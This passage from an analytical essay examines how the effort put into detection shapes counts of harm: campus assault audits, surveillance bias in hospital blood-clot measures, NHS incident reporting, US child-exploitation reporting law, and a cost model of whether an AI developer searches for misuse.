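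The sceptics have a better case on response rates, because the results will be too high if victims are more likely to answer. Westat's *New Data Released on Sexual Assault and Misconduct at 10 Universities* (2024) reports that a 2024 survey of ten universities received 42,133 responses, a rate of 23.4 per cent. Stanford, which paid students $25 each, had the highest response rate, 43 per cent, and nearly a third of its undergraduate women reported nonconsensual sexual contact, according to The Stanford Daily's *Nearly a third of undergraduate women report experiencing nonconsensual sexual contact*. If undergraduate women responded at that same rate and none of those who ignored the survey was a victim, the true share would be about 14 per cent, less than half the survey's estimate but still far above the Clery rate.

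### When auditors were watching

Surveys can't show how many reports a college received but left out of its crime statistics. Corey Rayburn Yung, a law professor at the University of Kansas, looked for such omissions in *Concealing Campus Sexual Assault* (2015). The Department of Education sometimes audits a college's crime reporting. An audit starts with a visit of a few days, and the case stays open for a year or more. If colleges normally record everything they hear about, an audit shouldn't change their numbers.

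Yung started with 269 universities that had at least 10,000 students, because smaller colleges often report zero and their rates are unstable. The department had audited 31 of the 269 between 2001 and 2012, and Yung compared the rates these 31 reported before, during and after the audits. Reported sexual assaults rose by about 44 per cent during an audit, then fell to a level statistically indistinguishable from the one before it, according to the abstract in PreventConnect's *Clery reporting and prevention* (2015). Reports also returned to their earlier level at universities that had been fined. Reported rates of aggravated assault, robbery and burglary did not change significantly at any stage.

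The University of Kansas, in *Professor* (2015), its news release on the study, describes universities as underreporting "by as much as 44 percent". If the count during an audit was complete, the usual count was missing

**1 − 1 / 1.44 = 0.31, or 31 per cent**

of the assaults that it should have contained. This is close to the 26 per cent of reported sexual offences that inspectors found police in England and Wales were failing to record. Nor is it a maximum, because even a perfect audit can't recover assaults that nobody reported.

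The average also hides large differences between universities. Yung says in *Many universities undercount sexual assaults on campus, research finds* (2015), a release from the American Psychological Association, that some of the 31 universities showed no rise. At Pennsylvania State University, the reported rate rose 14-fold during the investigation that followed the exposure of Jerry Sandusky, a football coach who had abused boys. That rise alone would add 42 percentage points to a simple average of the 31 universities' rises, so the reported rate at the typical audited university may have changed by much less than 44 per cent.

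Yung thinks it unlikely that students reported more assaults because they had heard about the audit. The reason, according to Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don’t Tell the Full Story*, is that a search of a large news database found only 17 reports about such audits before 2009. Police figures for the surrounding areas also showed no similar rise, which counts against a general increase in assaults or in victims' willingness to report them.

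This reply leaves other explanations open, though, because most of the audits followed local complaints about how a university had handled sexual assaults or other violent crimes. A campus scandal could persuade victims to come forward even if none of them had heard of the audit, and reports would drop again once the scandal faded. An unusually bad year could also have prompted the complaint, and an ordinary year afterwards would then look like a return to concealment. Because most of the audited universities had drawn complaints, the 31 per cent may not apply to universities that hadn't.

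*Determinants and Impacts of Office of Civil Rights Inquiries into Sexual Misconduct* (Hughes, McHenry-Sorber and Rose, 2023), a later study, examined a different kind of investigation: federal inquiries under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education. It compared colleges under investigation with similar colleges that were not, and found no significant difference in Clery reports in the years that followed. These inquiries examine how a college treats complaints, whereas Clery audits check its crime figures, so the results don't contradict Yung's. The estimates were also imprecise, with standard errors of about five reports a year or more. The study could easily have missed a 44 per cent rise at a university that normally reports ten assaults, since that would add only about four.

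Under-recording is still the most natural explanation for Yung's results, because staff have more discretion in recording sexual assaults than burglaries. The two people involved often know each other and give conflicting accounts, which makes a report easier to dismiss. But the evidence for a typical 44 per cent rise is weaker than the evidence that some universities left reports out.

Audits were also rare. The department conducted 31 in 12 years, and at that pace a university of this size could expect one about once a century.

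### Good news whichever way it moves

Colleges can present a rising count as a success. The Prospector Daily's *On campuses, sexual assault reports come faster than answers* (2015) found that 56 colleges reported more sexual assaults in their first filing after a Title IX investigation opened. It quotes one reaction, "students are coming forward and reporting, and that's really great".

There is good evidence that reports can rise steeply without a matching rise in assaults. In 2011 the federal government sent colleges a letter explaining what Title IX required when a student reported sexual violence. Aderholdt (2019), in *The 2011 Dear Colleague Letter*, analysed Clery data from 3,634 colleges between 2001 and 2017 and estimated that the letter increased reports by 350 per cent. National police data showed no comparable increase. The letter may not explain the whole increase, since student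 activists and the White House were campaigning on the subject in the same years, but the change was much too large to reflect student behaviour alone. The 56 colleges also look less remarkable, because reports were rising at colleges that nobody was investigating.

But a college can use this reading to excuse any number, by attributing a rise to victims' trust and a fall to its prevention programme. If it would treat either change as good news, the count is not evidence of trust or of successful prevention.

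A good enough survey can show whether a rise in reported assaults comes from more assaults or more reporting. Suppose reports at a college double from 20 to 40 in a year. If surveys estimate 400 assaults both before and after the rise, the share reported has gone from 5 to 10 per cent, and the college can fairly claim that students trust it more. If the surveys instead show assaults doubling from 400 to 800, the share is still 5 per cent and the campus has become twice as dangerous. A college that claims credit for a high count should also publish the survey.

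Comparisons between colleges only partly support the trust argument. In *A Comparison of Four Different Measures of Sexual Assault*, White Berheide (2025) compared Clery rates with climate surveys at 201 institutions and concluded that the two "largely tell the same story". If so, some colleges have high counts because more assaults happen there. White Berheide also found that nine of the ten factors that predicted a college's Clery rate predicted its ratio of reported to expected assaults, but this is weaker evidence. The expected number is a fixed share of women students, so both measures use the same Clery count and were bound to agree to some extent.

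Colleges have reasons to keep their crime counts low even when a high count would reflect well on them. *The Role of Title IX Coordinators on College and University Campuses* notes that encouraging reports shows good faith but can give a campus a reputation for danger. That fear may be exaggerated. *Any Press is Good Press?* (Lindo, Marcotte and colleagues, 2018) found that applications and enrolment rose after Title IX investigations. But administrators act on what they expect, and they have some reason to expect that more reports will bring an investigation. Hughes and colleagues found that colleges with more reported sexual misconduct were more likely to face one, and that colleges with suspicious zeros were less likely to.

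### When a zero means something

How surprising a zero is depends first on size. The 2013 Clery rate of 0.0288 per cent gives a rough expected count for a college of any size. If reports arrive independently of each other, the chance of a zero is e to the power of minus that expected count:

| Students | Expected reports a year | Chance of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 2,500 | 0.7 | 49% |
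| 10,000 | 2.9 | 6% |
| 20,000 | 5.8 | 0.3% |

A zero is expected from a college with 250 students, whether or not it keeps honest records. At a college with 20,000 students, a zero almost certainly means that the campus is very unusual or that reports aren't reaching the count. The real expected numbers are probably higher than the 2013 rate implies, because any under-recording has already lowered that rate. They also vary with the type of college, since students at residential colleges tend to report more assaults than students who commute.

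A college's size shows only which zeros need explaining. A zero becomes evidence of safety when the college has tried to hear about assaults, for instance by giving students a confidential way to report them and asking the local police for their records. Many colleges seem not to ask the police. The vast majority of the universities in Yung's study reported no off-campus sexual assaults in any given year, although federal rules require a "good faith" effort to get those figures from the police. A zero is stronger evidence if an outsider, such as an auditor, has checked it against the underlying files. How low a rate it can then support depends on how many cases somebody examined.

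Of the roughly 2,000 companies registered with the CyberTipline, about 300 submitted reports in 2025 and about 85 per cent submitted none. Like AAUW's 91 per cent, that figure is easy to over-interpret. Many of the companies that reported nothing may have had little to find, because they have few users or don't let people upload images. The total also includes every company that has registered to date, and some may since have closed.

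Other companies may not have looked. By the end of 2025, only 78 companies were using the list of known abuse images that NCMEC shares, fewer than 4 per cent of those registered. Companies can find material in other ways, and most of the 300 that filed must have done so, so it would be wrong to call every company that doesn't use the list negligent. To identify suspicious zeros, a regulator would need to know how many users each company that reported nothing has, whether those users can upload files, and whether the company scans the uploads. Anthropic's statement that it had searched its training data and had nothing to report is more informative than an unexplained zero, though readers still have to rely on the company's own account of the search.

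## Hospitals that look harder find more harm

In *Public reporting and preventable harm*, published in Today's Hospitalist, a hospital doctor wonders whether the occasional infection in the hospital's figures is due to differences between its patients and those elsewhere, or to thorough checks that catch infections other hospitals miss. For some kinds of harm, researchers can separate these explanations because they know how often each hospital tests its patients. They have done this mostly for blood clots after surgery or injury.

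A clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg, can break off, travel to the lungs and kill the patient. Hospitals try to prevent clots with blood-thinning drugs or mechanical devices. Many leg clots cause no symptoms. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study in which injured patients had weekly ultrasound scans. Doctors had not suspected 86 per cent of the clots the scans found.

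Some doctors routinely scan injured patients for blood clots, while others think that scanning people without symptoms is unnecessary and too expensive (Clark, 2011, *Pronovost*). Hospitals that scan routinely record more clots, even if their patients have no more of them. Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost, two doctors at Johns Hopkins, called this *surveillance bias* in a 2011 commentary in the medical journal JAMA. Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero (2023), in *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer*, define it as a difference in how often a condition appears that is caused by how people detect it rather than by a difference in risk.

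Payment rules make the problem worse. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, refused to pay hospitals for the extra care when a patient developed a clot after certain operations. Haut and Pronovost saw this as "a clear incentive to avoid diagnosing this event".

### Five times the scans, nearly three times the clots

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, tested the idea on most US hospitals. They used public quality data on 2,838 hospitals and Medicare claims for 954,926 patients who had one of 11 major operations at 2,786 hospitals. For each hospital, they calculated how often staff gave the recommended preventive treatment, how often staff scanned for clots, and how many clots were recorded, adjusted for patients' risks. They also scored hospitals on signs of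 quality such as size and accreditations.

They then divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned. The clot rate rose at each step:

| | Lowest quarter for scanning | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots recorded per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Scans for each clot recorded | 6 | 12 |

The last row shows that the heavy scanners needed twice as many scans per clot, so they were probably scanning many patients who had less obvious signs or none. If they had ordered more scans only because more of their patients had clots and swollen legs, each scan should have been about as likely to find a clot as elsewhere. Chung, Ju and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of hospital factors associated with hospital postoperative venous thromboembolism imaging utilisation*, also found that scanning rates depended on whether a hospital trains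 doctors, on the local risk of malpractice suits and on the local market, which suggests that patients' needs explain little of the variation.

Hospitals in the top quarter for quality recorded 6.4 clots per 1,000 patients, against 4.8 in the bottom quarter, even though they gave preventive treatment to slightly more of their patients (95.5 per cent against 93.3 per cent). That difference in treatment is probably too small to lower the clot rate much. More scanning could well explain why the better hospitals' rate was a third higher, though large hospitals may also take patients whose risks do not show up fully in insurance claims.

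Critics raised that objection about claims data, so *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014) used clinical data from 208 hospitals. The share of patients with a clot within 30 days of surgery rose from 1.13 per cent in the quarter of hospitals that scanned least to 1.92 per cent in the quarter that scanned most. No other hospital feature was significantly associated with the clot rate. The bias therefore still appeared in better data, but it looked smaller, at a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.7.

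The differences can be larger where some hospitals scan everyone on a schedule. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* pooled studies of patients with severe head injuries. Doctors found clots in 5.5 per cent of patients when they scanned only if they suspected one, in 15.1 per cent when they scanned everyone a week after admission, and in 20.7 per cent when they scanned everyone twice a week. The two higher figures each come from a single group of patients, so some of the gap may be due to chance or differences between the patients.

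Researchers have studied this bias much less in other kinds of hospital harm. A 2017 review of surveillance bias in several safety measures, summarised in IVTEAM's *Surveillance bias influences CLABSI outcomes*, found ten articles on clots but only one on bloodstream infections from catheters. Hospitals that look harder for infections should also find more of them. Lin, Hota and colleagues (2010), in *Quality of Traditional Surveillance for Public Reporting of Nosocomial Bloodstream Infection Rates*, warn that comparisons of published infection rates are valid only if hospitals look for infections consistently.

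### What Medicare and the rankings did next

The measure that Bilimoria and colleagues criticised is called Patient Safety Indicator 12 (PSI 12). According to MDedge, they concluded that it scored hospitals on how much they scan rather than on their care.

U.S. News & World Report reduced its reliance on such indicators in its 2016–17 hospital rankings. It cut the weight of the patient safety score from 10 to 5 per cent and moved the difference to survival, as Becker's Hospital Review's *US News changes quality measurements for upcoming hospital rankings* reports. The magazine cited a review of the research and advice from clinicians, not surveillance bias in particular, but the change shifted weight to an outcome that hospitals cannot miss by testing less.

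Medicare kept PSI 12 as one of ten measures in a composite score, which it combines with five infection rates to decide which hospitals to penalise. The worst-scoring quarter lose 1 per cent of their Medicare payments, according to *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, a page by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A high clot rate can therefore still cost a hospital money, though the rate is a small part of the total score.

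AHRQ, the federal agency that maintains the indicator, has narrowed its definition. *PSI 12 Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* (2025) counts only lung clots and clots in the upper part of the leg, while an older version also counted clots in the lower leg. The change excludes some of the less dangerous clots that heavy scanning finds, but clots higher in the leg still count even if they cause no symptoms.

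On July 31, 2026, Medicare adopted a new measure of clots after surgery but left the penalty scheme unchanged (CMS, *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System*, 2026). Reporting is voluntary at first and becomes compulsory two years later. HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026) explains that the measure counts a clot when a scan shows it and treatment with blood thinners starts within 24 hours of the scan. The treatment rule may exclude clots too minor to treat, but a hospital that does not scan will still record no clots.

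The new measure can also miss clots that appear after a patient goes home. It counts them for 30 days, but only if the scan and treatment appear in the same record system as the operation. CMS acknowledged that hospitals with several record systems may look better because they capture fewer of these later clots, but replied that about 75 per cent of patients with complications return to the same hospital and that many clots occur before discharge. However, *Trends and Risk Factors for Venous Thromboembolism Among Hospitalized Medical Patients* (Neeman, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that among patients admitted for reasons other than surgery, 77.6 per cent of hospital-related clots appeared after discharge.

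Medicare will drop two measures of preventive treatment at the same time, because it considers counting clots closer to what patients care about. Many hospitals and other commenters wanted to keep them. One good reason to do so is that a measure of treatment doesn't depend on how many clots a hospital finds. Braun, Kolbusz and colleagues warn in *Venous thromboembolism performance measurement in the United States* that designers of outcome measures need to take care to minimise surveillance bias.

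### Incident reports and safety culture

No scan can detect most hospital errors. When a patient gets the wrong dose or falls out of bed, the event enters the statistics only if staff report it. The English health service has collected such reports in a national database since 2003. Trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals, have had to report severe incidents since 2010, but staff usually report the rest voluntarily and anonymously, as *Diagnostic error in the emergency department* explains.

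People who work on patient safety in England have often argued that a high number of reports is a sign of a good safety culture, in which staff admit mistakes because they expect managers to fix the cause rather than punish them. On this view, a low count is more worrying than a high one. But a high count could also mean that a hospital is dangerous. The regulator already uses reporting rates when it assesses hospitals, so it matters which interpretation is right.

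Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, set out to test the optimistic view. They expected hospitals with lower death rates, happier patients and fewer legal claims to report more incidents. The full database held 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital trusts. For the comparison between hospitals they used 2011, when the typical trust reported 5.87 incidents per 100 admissions. A correlation of 1 or −1 in the table below would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly or were exact opposites, and 0 that they were unrelated:

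| Compared with a trust's reporting rate | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for patients' risks | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Legal claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Staff reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | <0.01 |
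| Staff say the trust punishes those involved | −0.18 | 0.03 |

The first three rows support neither interpretation, since trusts with many reports were neither safer nor more dangerous by these measures. The other four rows come from a national staff survey. Trusts where more staff had seen an incident did not report significantly more, but trusts where staff felt encouraged to report did. High reporting is therefore weakly correlated with one part of a good safety culture, the willingness to report. Howell and colleagues did not find that this culture came with safer care, and they advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety.

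Their figures don't support the stronger conclusion in their abstract, that trusts with more reports had significantly fewer legal claims. The correlation of −0.15 could easily be due to chance, and the link was weaker still after they accounted for other features of the trusts (p = 0.49). Legal claims were significantly linked to reports of *harm*, but in the opposite direction, with trusts that had more claims reporting more harm.

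They also found fewer reports of harm at trusts with more doctors per bed. More doctors may make care safer, as they suggest, but doctors also file fewer reports than other staff, so these trusts might be recording less of the harm that occurs.

The lack of correlation with death rates is limited evidence about safety, because most hospital deaths are not the result of errors, and Howell and colleagues cite research showing only a weak link between this death rate and avoidable deaths. Some trusts may also report a lot because much goes wrong, and others because staff are candid. These effects could cancel each other out, leaving no relationship between the reporting rate and safety.

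### How much harm the reports miss

Researchers can check voluntary reports by counting the harm described in patients' records. Howell and colleagues cite two such comparisons. A 2007 study at one English hospital found that the reporting system had picked up only 5 per cent of the incidents that harmed patients. A US government inspector reported in 2012 that hospitals' reporting systems captured 14 per cent of the harm to Medicare patients. Staff often did not realise that an event counted as harm.

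At detection rates this low, a small change in how readily staff report can double the count. Reporting can also change greatly over time. The English database received 66,931 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone.

The 2011 figures suggest that the English system was by then catching more than 5 per cent. About 29 per cent of reports involved harm, so a typical trust reported roughly 1.7 harmful incidents per 100 admissions. *Patient safety indicators for England from hospital administrative data* cites record reviews that found harm in 4 to 16 per cent of admissions. If every report described a separate case that reviewers would also have counted, the system caught between a tenth and two-fifths of the harm. The real share was probably lower, because reports include minor harm that reviewers usually leave out.

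### What each remedy costs

Hospitals and regulators have tried several ways around the problem, and each one gives something up.

One is to count only harm that is noticeable without testing, such as a clot that causes symptoms. Evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that restricting a count to serious cases helps. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* compared 16 studies of intensive care patients. Doctors found more lung clots where they scanned a larger share of patients, and the share scanned accounted for 69 per cent of the variation between studies. For clots in the lungs' larger vessels, it accounted for 14 per cent, which could be due to chance, though 16 studies are too few to rule out a modest effect. Howell and colleagues' data weakly support the same conclusion: reports of deaths, unlike reports in general, were slightly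 more common at trusts with high death rates.

A count limited to serious cases is small, so it varies widely by chance. A hospital that expects five symptomatic clots a year may record as few as two or as many as nine. The count also excludes silent clots, which can matter. In a study of more than 200,000 patients with head injuries, a leg clot was the strongest predictor of a lung clot. But routine scanning finds more leg clots without reducing the number of lung clots, so it is unclear how much skipping the scans harms patients.

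Regulators could instead adjust for how much a hospital tests. The simplest adjustment, dividing clots by scans, reverses the bias. In Bilimoria and colleagues' data, the hospitals that scanned least would have about 16 clots per 100 scans and those that scanned most about 8, so the first group would look twice as dangerous. A hospital could also improve its score by ordering pointless scans. A statistical model can do better, but it may hide bad care. If poor prevention gives more patients swollen legs, doctors will order more scans, and the model will attribute some of the extra clots to the scanning.

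Haut and Pronovost preferred standard rules for which patients hospitals should screen and with what test. Comparisons would then be fair, but the scans cost money and false alarms would lead to unnecessary treatment. Where screening would cost too much, they suggested measuring what share of patients who developed a clot had received proper preventive treatment. A regulator can learn something about care from that share even if the hospital found only some of its clots. But Braun and colleagues note that rewards for preventive treatment may encourage doctors to give blood thinners to low-risk patients, who can then bleed, and that staff sometimes add to records after discharge to pass a measure.

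Auditing a random sample of records finds harm that staff wrote down but never reported. It takes a lot of skilled time, and the result depends on what reviewers agree to count as harm. *What is the NHS Safety Thermometer?* adds that hospitals have difficulty detecting change over time when they use existing methods of measuring harm on a large scale. Reviewers also cannot find a silent clot in the records of a patient whom nobody scanned.

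Checking only the reported cases takes less work but measures only precision. In *Patient Safety Indicator-12 Rarely Identifies Problems with Quality of Care*, staff at one hospital reviewed 161 clots that the indicator had flagged over two years and removed seven from the count, for a precision of about 96 per cent.

The last option is to stop ranking hospitals by their reports and use the reports only for learning. The English database began this way, as a source of national safety warnings, before regulators started to look at each hospital's rate. Howell and colleagues want hospitals to use the written descriptions to understand why incidents happen, rather than count how often. A pharmacist's report of a wrong dose caught in time is useful for this however many other reports the hospital files. But patients choosing a hospital, and regulators deciding which one to inspect, would need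 another way to compare them. For the most serious errors, Howell and colleagues favour a short national list of tightly defined incidents, as in Hong Kong, where hospitals must report certain events.

### Symptomatic clots and flagged prompts

For comparing AI developers, the most useful of these remedies is to count only severe harm that people notice without searching for it. A fraud that empties somebody's savings, or an attack planned with a chatbot, is like a clot that makes a leg swell, because people outside the company notice it even if the developer never looks. A flagged prompt is more like a clot found on a routine scan. The number of flags depends on how much the developer examines, and many flagged prompts would never have led to harm.

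Counting severe cases would also give developers a better incentive. If a developer finds a plan for an attack and the police stop it, the developer's count of flags goes up but the number of attacks goes down. A count of severe cases would also include an attack planned with an open-weight model on somebody's own computer.

The remedy works less well for AI when a harm is hard to trace to a particular model. A doctor can confirm a suspected clot with a scan, but fraud investigators may need the suspect's devices or the developer's logs to identify the model used. A developer that keeps few logs could then escape the count, which would bring back part of the bias. Severe cases are also rare, so a developer with three in a year is not clearly worse than one with a single case. For the worst harms, such as a biological attack, waiting to count cases that have already hurt people would be too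 late.

The other remedies have more specialised uses. Adjusting for testing requires figures on coverage and sensitivity that developers rarely publish. Random audits may work better for AI than for clots, because a conversation log often contains the misuse even if nobody flagged it at the time. Flags are useful for learning, because a new method of fraud is worth knowing about even if the developer has missed many others.

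Haut and Pronovost's idea of looking back from the outcome to the care also applies to AI misuse. For each severe case that comes to light, an investigator could ask whether the developer's systems examined the conversations, whether they flagged them, and what staff did next. In the Tumbler Ridge case, such a review would find that the failure came after detection, because OpenAI had already suspended the account.

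Such reviews would make a developer's detection look worse than it is, because they would miss the attacks it stopped. Suppose users plan 100 attacks, the developer flags 80 of them, and its reports to the police stop 70. The developer had flagged 10 of the 30 attacks that go ahead. An investigator who saw only those 30 would put its detection rate at a third, when it was 80 per cent.

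## Reporting duties that can make looking costly

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, an AI developer must report an apparent child sexual exploitation offence "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. The provision does not require the developer to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for offences.

A company can be fined only if it knowingly and willfully fails to report an offence, so a company that never finds out about the offence risks no fine. The maximum fine for a company with at least 100 million monthly users is $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. For smaller companies, the maximums are $600,000 and $850,000.

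### Why Congress does not order companies to search

The main reason is the Fourth Amendment, which generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search somebody's private files. It does not restrict companies acting on their own, so Google can scan what its customers upload and pass the results to the police. But a company that searches because the law compels it to may count as an agent of the government, and the amendment would then apply. Government encouragement can also be enough to make a private search count as a government one. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests that railways had chosen to run as government searches, because federal rules had removed legal barriers to the tests and the government wanted the results.

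Defendants in abuse-image cases have argued that internet companies act as government agents when they scan users' messages. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010), a federal appeals court rejected that argument about AOL's scanning of a customer's emails, partly because the reporting law did not require AOL to search. Another appeals court reasoned similarly about Google in *United States v. Miller* (2020). If Congress made scanning compulsory, defendants could argue that every scan was a warrantless government search, and ask judges to exclude the images and any evidence they led to.

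The defendants might lose, because the Supreme Court upheld the railway tests as reasonable and a court could find scanning for known abuse images reasonable too. But if they won, prosecutors could lose many cases that began with a company's report, so legislators have good reason to keep searching voluntary.

A company that finds an abuse image must report it, preserve the material for a year, store it securely and limit which staff can see it. A company that doesn't scan avoids these duties. American courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but the no-search clause probably makes it hard to treat a company this way merely for not scanning.

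Congress has removed one deterrent to looking. Companies are exempt from civil and criminal liability for reporting and preserving material, unless they engage in intentional or reckless misconduct, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. They still have to pay reviewers and face the publicity that comes with a high count.

### Ten times as many trafficking reports

The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology (REPORT) Act*, which became law on May 7, 2024, added child sex trafficking and online enticement to the crimes companies must report. It also raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report, previously $150,000, and extended the time companies must preserve material from 90 days to a year. It did not change the no-search clause.

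The Act works as a natural experiment, because it changed what companies had to report without changing what traffickers do. NCMEC published these counts for the first half of each year:

| Reports, January to June | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sex trafficking | 5,976 | 62,891 | 10.5-fold |
| Online enticement | 292,951 | 518,720 | 1.8-fold |

The tenfold jump doesn't mean that ten times as many children were trafficked. NCMEC attributes it to the Act and points to no such rise in victims. A rise that large within a year should have been obvious in sources that don't depend on companies, such as police rescues.

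Suppose the Act changed only r, the share of flagged cases that companies report. Since r cannot exceed 1, companies reported at most 5,976 / 62,891, or 9.5 per cent, of the trafficking cases they flagged before the Act. The same calculation gives at most 56 per cent for enticement. The Act would then have had a smaller effect on enticement because companies were already reporting much of it voluntarily.

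The timing fits this explanation. The 323 per cent rise NCMEC reported for all of 2025 was much smaller than the rise for the first half of 2025. If both figures are right, companies filed at least 8,900 trafficking reports in the second half of 2024, about 50 per cent more than in the first half of 2024. Reports were already climbing within months of the Act. A change in the rules should produce a jump like this, followed by slower growth once both periods being compared fall under the new rules.

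Some of the new reports may describe the kinds of cases that companies previously reported under other categories. NCMEC describes buyers who approach children directly and offer to pay for sex acts, often asking for images first as a "preview". Before the Act, a company might have filed such a case as enticement or CSAM. In 2024, NCMEC issued guidelines to help companies comply with the new duty, which may have led some to label such cases as trafficking instead. The higher fines also gave companies more reason to over-report.

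None of this rules out a real increase in trafficking. The Act applied to every American company at once, so there is no unaffected American group to compare with. Foreign companies, which make up 23 per cent of those registered with the CyberTipline, report voluntarily and could serve as a rough comparison. If their trafficking reports stayed flat while American companies' reports rose tenfold, there would be much stronger evidence that the rise came from a change in reporting.

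The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the duty discourages searching. The Act did not require companies to look for anything, so many of the extra reports probably concern cases they already knew about or could easily flag. A company that responded by looking less would have filed fewer reports, and nobody would notice from the 62,891 reports that its cases were missing.

### How a fine can punish monitoring

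Economists have studied reporting duties mainly through pollution and corporate crime. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) analyses schemes that let offenders report themselves. Suppose the fine for an offence is 1,000 and the authority catches 2 per cent of offenders, so the expected fine is 20. If the authority fines anyone who confesses just under 20, offenders will confess, and the deterrent will be almost as strong as before. The authority saves money because it need not look for people who have confessed. Offenders also benefit because they face a small, certain fine instead of a small risk of a large one.

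Kaplow and Shavell's offenders already know what they have done, but Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, point out that companies often don't. They cite an estimate by the oil company Occidental Petroleum that it had 140,000 points to monitor for leaks at four Texas plants. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users is in much the same position. It has to search before it has anything to report, and searching may increase its chance of being punished.

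Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman examined this problem in 1997 for companies that are liable for their employees' offences. Under strict liability, a company pays for every offence that comes to light, however careful it was. Monitoring deters some offences but exposes others. If employees commit 10 offences a year and the authorities learn of 10 per cent, the company expects one fine a year. If monitoring cuts the offences to six but raises the share the authorities learn of to 30 per cent, the company expects 1.8 fines, so its expected fines rise even though offences fall. Arlen had proposed in an earlier paper that the fine depend on how much the company had monitored.

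During a costly review of its Colorado brewery, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. It told the state, which then sought more than $1 million in fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that the state would never have known without the company's investigation.

In their model, changing the size of the fine alone does not solve the problem, because an internal audit leaves documents and witnesses that make a regulator more likely to catch the company. In one example, the chance is 30 per cent for a company that has investigated and 15 per cent for one that has not. If a leak does 100 worth of damage and the fine is 333, a company that has investigated expects to pay 100, so it will fix the leak whenever the repair costs less than the damage. A company that has not investigated expects to pay only 50.

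If the repair costs 70, society would gain 30 from finding and fixing the leak. The company would have to pay for an investigation and then spend 70 to avoid an expected fine of 50, so it prefers not to know. Doubling the fine would correct this, but a company that had investigated would then expect a fine of 200 and might spend up to 200 to repair damage worth 100.

The ideal solution is to fine companies 333 if they investigated and 667 if they didn't. Companies would then expect to pay 100 whether or not they investigated. But a regulator seldom knows how hard a company has looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest three things it could observe instead.

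The fine could depend partly on how the regulator found out about a problem. Internal documents about the problem are a sign that the company investigated it, so the fine should be lower when the regulator finds them. In the article's example, the regulator finds such documents in 70 per cent of the cases caught at companies that investigated and in 20 per cent at the others. Fines of one and a third times the damage with documents, and eight times without, make the expected fine equal to the damage for both kinds of company. (The article's text gives the lower fine as one-third of the damage, but its equations require one and a third.) Under this rule, a log showing that an AI developer's classifier had flagged a conversation would count in the developer's favour, whereas at present it is more likely to be evidence against the developer.

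A regulator could also charge companies less for violations they disclose. This works in the model because a company can disclose only what it has investigated and its disclosures are always true. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that in reality a company might report its minor violations to draw attention away from serious ones. The regulator still needs inspectors to make its threat against silent companies believable.

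Their last proposal would punish companies for ignorance, with an extra fine for damage they would have repaired if they had known about it. US child safety law, by contrast, fines only companies that knew.

### A developer decides whether to look

A simple calculation shows how these incentives affect a misuse count. Suppose that each case a developer finds costs it 40 in review, liability and publicity. A case that it leaves unfound costs it 1,000 if an outsider, such as a journalist or the police, exposes it, and nothing otherwise. The developer saves money by looking when

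**cost of finding a case < chance of exposure × cost of exposure.**

With a 2 per cent chance of exposure, an unfound case costs the developer 20 on average, half as much as finding it. The table shows two changes that would reverse the decision:

| | Cost of finding | Chance of exposure | Expected cost if unfound | Does it look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 2% | 20 | No |
| Outsiders expose more cases | 40 | 5% | 50 | Yes |
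| Finding becomes cheaper | 10 | 2% | 20 | Yes |

At a cost of 40, the developer starts looking once the chance of exposure passes 4 per cent. If users commit 500 acts of misuse a year and a search finds them all, the published count then rises from zero to 500 with no change in users' behaviour.

The count can also fall to zero because a reporting duty makes looking too costly. The developer in the last row looks because finding a case costs it only 10. If a new law adds 15 worth of paperwork to each case, the cost rises to 25 and the developer stops looking. Its count then drops from 500 to zero, and legislators who relied on the count would wrongly think that their law had ended the misuse.

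A stricter duty to report may have a similar effect on a developer that has been dealing with misuse quietly. Suppose finding a case and banning the user costs the developer 15, and reporting the case as well raises the total to 40. Without a duty to report, the developer looks for misuse and bans the users but doesn't report them. If a duty is strictly enforced, it becomes too risky not to report the cases it finds, so the developer does better not to look. The published count is zero either way, but under the stricter law the developer no longer bans the users.

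The model leaves out the cost of searching, which a developer pays even when it finds nothing. If scanning costs 20,000 a year and finds 500 cases, it adds 40 to the cost of each case. That brings the total to 80 per case, so the developer loses money by looking even when exposure would cost it an expected 50.

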